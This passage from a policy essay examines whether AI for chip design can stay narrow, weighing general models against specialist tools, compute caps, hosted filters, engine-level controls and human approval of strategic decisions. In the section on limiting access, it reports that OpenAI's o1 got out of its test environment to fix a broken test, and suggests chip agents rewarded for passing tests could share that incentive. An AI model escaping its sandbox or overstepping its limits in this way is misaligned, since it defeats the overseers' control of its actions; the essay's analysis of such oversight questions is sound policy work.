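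With language models, generality and autonomy are harder to separate. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that laboratories encourage this because customers want it. A frontier model is general before anyone connects it to a simulator. Once it can run the simulator and revise its own code, it has, to some degree, all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

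### From better chips to better AI

Chip design deserves special attention because AI runs on chips. If a new chip does more work for the same money, a laboratory can train a larger model or run more copies of the one it has. Those models can then help design the next chip.

Aguirre describes this loop as one of several that run at different speeds. AI systems that write their own tools could improve within days or weeks. Improvement through better hardware takes years because it depends on the hardware development cycle. Faster chip design would therefore speed up one of the slowest loops.

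The effect can be large over a decade. In the earlier example, a fivefold speed-up of RTL and verification cut the time between starting a design and having chips in quantity from 34 months to 24.4. If each generation of chips doubles the work done per watt, and each design starts when the previous chip is available, then after ten years chips would be about 12 times as efficient without the speed-up and 30 times with it. Real companies work on several generations at once, and much of each improvement comes from the factory and better memory, so AI's contribution would be smaller.

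Better chips would also weaken Aguirre's own plan, which relies on legal caps on the computation used for AI. He acknowledges that such caps will be harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30% a year. By his very rough figures, a cluster just large enough to require reporting costs about $5 million. At that rate of decline, it would cost $840,000 after five years and $140,000 after ten, which many more organisations could afford.

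Narrow tools would speed up this loop too. NVIDIA's cell-layout program, NVCell, contributes to better AI hardware without using a language model. Drexler accepts this and expects specialised services to make AI research extremely fast. Keeping the tools narrow therefore does little for someone who mainly fears the pace of progress. It matters more to someone who fears what a single system could do, or who doesn't want demand for better chips to fund more general AI.

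### The argument against the hope

The case that chip design will need general AI has four steps:

1. The best systems for much of the work now rest on general models.
2. This will last.
3. A truly narrow substitute would cost more than designers would accept.
4. So the work of improving AI hardware passes through general models.

### How much of the work rests on general models

The evidence for general models is strong in writing RTL, planning tests and finding the cause of failures. The best recent results come from general models or from models built on them. When NVIDIA replaced the specialist model in its RTL agent, ACE-RTL, with general models, performance did not measurably drop.

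A defender of narrow AI can answer that these are the easy parts to hand over. Engines still simulate, route and check timing, and no chip can be made without them. The defender can also argue that the most valuable AI in the field is still narrow, because NVCell, by NVIDIA's account, saves more engineering time than anyone has demonstrated with a language model in chip design.

Keeping AI narrow makes sense for layout, although general models given written advice have begun to match specialised placers there. The case is weaker for chip design as a whole. Verification alone takes up much of the engineers' time on a typical project, and most of that work involves reading specifications, writing code and interpreting logs. Companies already had specialist tools and are now buying a replacement for some of the work that people did around them. Narrow programs have little to offer for that work.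 However, the evidence still comes mostly from small modules, and the claims about whole chips come from the companies that made them.

### Whether the specialists could return

General models may not keep their lead on every hardware task. Specialists have fallen behind and recovered before, as CraftRTL did against GPT-4o and ACE-RTL's generator did against GPT-5. Cadence and Synopsys both claim that their newest specialists beat general models. Vendors can also train on engine runs and private designs that AI laboratories can't see without a contract.

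However, the success of these specialists only partly supports the case for narrow AI, because each builds at least partly on a broader model. ChipNeMo began as LLaMA2, Maestro is built partly on Nemotron, and ACE-RTL's generator began as a Qwen coding model. Their results show that further training on chip data helps, but not whether the specialists still need what their base models learned about everything else.

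Broad training may help a chip-design model only because it is an efficient way to learn English grammar and the habits of programming. If so, a developer could in principle build a model that designs chips and does little else. Alternatively, the model may draw on its broad knowledge all the time. An engineer who reads that a counter records failed password attempts knows that the counter shouldn't wrap around to zero, because she knows what passwords are for. A model that knew only Verilog would need the specification to state that requirement.

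Existing experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI for chip design needs general training. General training did not improve the first Codex's final performance, but Codex had plenty of Python to learn from, and there is far less Verilog. NVIDIA found that better base models made better chip specialists, which suggests that general ability helps, though the stronger base models may just have been better at learning.

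A cleaner experiment would be to remove a good specialist model's knowledge of unrelated fields and repeat the chip tests. If the scores didn't drop, narrow ability would be enough. The ChipNeMo, ACE-RTL and Maestro developers have not reported such a test.

Aguirre doesn't expect useful tools to start out narrow. If computation were capped, he thinks developers would use perhaps half of it for general training and half for a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and would also have "near-human general intelligence". He also points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Chip verification may well require similarly broad knowledge.

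Large circuit models, trained on netlists and layouts, would be a more promising route to a narrow system, but even Qiang Xu's proposal for them relies on a language model to capture the designer's intent.

### What a narrow substitute would cost

Designers could do without language models, as nearly all of them did until 2023. Their projects would take longer, but how much longer depends on whose figures one believes. The table uses the earlier example of an imaginary 20-month project in which RTL and verification take 12 months. It applies each claimed speed-up to all 12 months, which is a generous assumption because Fujitsu measured only productivity in writing RTL.

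| Speed-up | Who claims it | Project with general models | Extra time without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 times | Fujitsu | 17.2 to 18.9 months | 1.1 to 2.8 months |
| 2 times | Synopsys, typical case | 14 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | Synopsys, best cases | 10.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 50 times | Synopsys, reaching validated RTL | 8.2 months | 11.8 months |

Giving up general models would be a very large loss if the vendors' largest speed claims are right, but a tolerable one if only the customer's range can be trusted. It is inconsistent to dismiss the speed claims as marketing and also say that designers couldn't manage without the products.

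Even a two-month delay can matter, though, if your competitors don't face it too. This is a strong reason to expect that no company will give up general models on its own, but a weaker objection to a rule that binds everyone, since all the competitors would then be slower.

The other possibility is a language model trained from the start for chip design alone. Data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. Even NVIDIA, with all its designs and manuals, trained ChipNeMo on only about 24 billion tokens, some of them repeats, and much of what a chip model needs to understand is ordinary English. A company that designs advanced chips could afford the computing. Training LLaMA2-70B took Meta 1.72 million processor-hours, or about $3.4 million at the $2 an hour used in NVIDIA's cost study.

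General models could help to fill the gap. Deng and colleagues used two of them to write the 1.7 million exercises for ACE-RTL. A new model could be trained on such exercises without the rest of the internet, which would keep it narrow even though general models wrote the exercises. CodeV-R1 came fairly close to this by imitating DeepSeek-R1, but its developers started from a Qwen coding model, so it doesn't show what a model trained only on chip design could do.

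Some narrow systems need very little computation. According to Aguirre, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But AlphaFold, like a placer, has a fixed kind of input and a clear measure of success. Turning a specification into RTL has neither, so AlphaFold is a better guide to how much computation a narrow placer would need than to how much a narrow Verilog writer would.

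The claim that a narrow substitute would cost too much is therefore the weakest step in the argument. It may be true, but no one has made the comparison needed to support it. The cost would also depend on the law. Aguirre concedes that a system of separate, understandable parts may take more engineering than one enormous model, but argues that limits on computation would make the system of parts more practical.

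### Whether the next chips need more general models

Leading vendors already use general models for some of the work of improving AI hardware, but that doesn't mean they need more general ones. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Chip designers could likewise keep using existing models. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K2.6 solve most CVDP tasks when they can see the tests, and a company could use them for a decade because both are open-weight.

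General models can also improve a design tool that then runs without them, as they did with the synthesis program ABC. If governments halted the development of larger models, designers would keep all such improvements already made.

The argument supports the prediction that, in a market without restrictions, designers will want each new general model because it helps them a little more than the last, and some of the money they spend will reach the companies that develop it. This connection is unusually direct with GPT-Synopsys, because OpenAI receives a share of the revenue. The argument doesn't prove that better chips require ever more general AI, and a narrow alternative may still be possible. But this incentive is a real setback for anyone who hoped that chip design would give nobody a reason to build more general AI.

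### Trying out a rule

If a government permitted "only narrow AI for chip design", whether a product was legal would depend on which sense of "narrow" the rule used.

| Product | Narrow training data? | Narrow ability? | Could its use be kept narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes, it has no other use |
| ChipNeMo | No | No | Yes, while NVIDIA keeps it in-house |
| Maestro | Not its language models | Probably not | On Cadence's cloud, yes; on customers' machines, with difficulty |
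| GPT-Synopsys | No | Probably not | Yes, because OpenAI hosts it |
| Claude Code with Siemens's tools | No | No | Siemens could limit its own agents, but not Claude Code |

A rule about training data or ability would leave only DSO.ai and ban most of the products that vendors launched in 2026, including the ones they call specialists. A rule about permitted use could allow nearly all of them, but the models would remain as general as before. A rule that AI must be "narrow" is therefore either very demanding or fairly weak, depending on how it defines the word, and a legislator who didn't define it would leave that choice to the courts or vendors.

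If Cadence's "trained decision models" only choose settings, as DSO.ai does, they could pass even the strict rule while the language models in the same product failed it. Regulators would then have to examine each part of a product separately.

A strict rule would also have to cover general assistants that aren't sold for chip design. An engineer can ask Claude or ChatGPT for a four-bit counter, so their developers would have to make them refuse. Blocking Verilog would be fairly easy because the language is distinctive, but the engineer could ask for the same circuit in the Python library PyMTL3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only about half as many tasks in PyMTL3 as in Verilog, so the block would have some effect but wouldn't stop a determined user. It also wouldn't affect Kimi or GLM running on the engineer's own computer.

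The rule also wouldn't cover a general model that had improved an engine such as ABC, because an inspector who looked only at the tools on a designer's machine would find nothing wrong.

Aguirre's proposal avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require every tool to be narrow. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and treat systems that are weak, narrow or passive more lightly. DSO.ai would qualify as narrow. A chatbot like ChipNeMo's would qualify as passive because it answers questions and leaves engineers to act. Hundreds of frontier-model agents working on a chip overnight would be harder to classify. Their developer would need to show that people controlled them, and Aguirre wants such a guarantee to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Vendors have not published guarantees of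 this kind, though they have published many figures for speed.

### Limiting access and removing abilities

Defenders of narrow AI can accept that the models are general and still limit how people use them through a hosted service. For example, OpenAI could restrict GPT-Synopsys to customers with a Synopsys licence and reject requests that have nothing to do with chips.

However, the filter would have to be loose. Chip designers write reference models in Python, scripts in Tcl and documents in English, and an agent may have to read a communication standard or a paper on encryption. A filter that allowed all of this would also allow a lot of ordinary programming. Aguirre's proposal to build controls into AI chips wouldn't solve the problem either. Such controls could measure how much a model computes and identify who runs it, but they couldn't distinguish a request for a memory controller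 from a request for malware.

A harness can limit an agent further by giving it only certain files and tools, assuming the agent stays within those limits. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A chip agent rewarded for passing tests could have a similar incentive, so something other than the model's instructions needs to enforce the limits.

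The engines offer another point of control that few other fields have. An agent can't take an advanced chip to tape-out without a commercial layout and sign-off engine, and three companies dominate that market. A government could require those companies to have their engines accept commands only from approved models. RTL and verification would be harder to control this way because free simulators are good enough for much of that work. The vendors would also resist, since agents run their engines more often than people do.

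Removing a model's other abilities would be more reliable than restricting access, if it worked. Drexler argues that optimising a system for quality and efficiency at one task would concentrate its computation on that task. ChipNeMo's training did not narrow it in this way, but NVIDIA had taken care to preserve its general ability. A developer who wanted a narrow model would try to remove that ability, and might succeed.

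If a developer removes an ability from an open-weight model, the removal might not last. Aguirre notes that anyone with a model's parameters can strip out its safety measures through further training. Further training could probably also restore the removed ability. An ability the model never had would be harder to add, which is a reason to prefer training a narrow model from the start, despite the shortage of data.

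### Keeping people in charge

Human approval is the most practical safeguard in chip design, and Gwern's objection to it is weaker here than in trading. Suppose an engineer takes an hour to approve each attempt. If each attempt is a 12-hour layout run, removing the engineer cuts the time per attempt from 13 hours to 12. If it is a one-minute simulation, removing her makes the loop 61 times faster. Companies will therefore have a strong incentive to let agents run simulations unsupervised, but little reason to let them make layout decisions without asking.

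Some decisions are too consequential to hand over to AI in any case. Drexler distinguishes tactical choices, where speed can justify giving control to AI, from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice. In chip design, choosing the next tool setting is tactical, while setting the architecture and approving a tape-out are strategic. A few days of human review for those strategic decisions add little time to a project that lasts more than a year.

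Gwern would reply that reviewers lose their skills as they come to rely on the machine, and eventually introduce more errors than they fix. In chess, people who worked with programs went from choosing the moves to making mistakes that the opposing program could exploit. An engineer who approves hundreds of coverage goals a day could also end up doing more harm than good. Chip design has an advantage over chess because independent engines check much of the work, but they can't check whether the specification was right.

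Human approval also protects the chip more than it limits the AI. An engineer can stop a bad design from reaching the factory, but the model that produced it is still general, and its developer still earns money from it. Approval fits Aguirre's idea of a controllable tool, but it doesn't make chip design less dependent on general models.

Keeping AI for chip design narrow would take a rule that forbids what the market prefers, which governments sometimes impose. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or stop the adoption of agents but expects the pressure for them to continue. A rule in one country would also send some of the work elsewhere. Aguirre makes this point about bans in general, and chip design would be easy to move because a design team needs computers and licences but no factory of its own. China already has an EDA vendor with its own agent, and some of the best open-weight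 models for RTL come from Chinese companies. Unless China agreed to a similar ban, banning general models in American chip design would impose the extra months shown in the table on American designers but not on their competitors.
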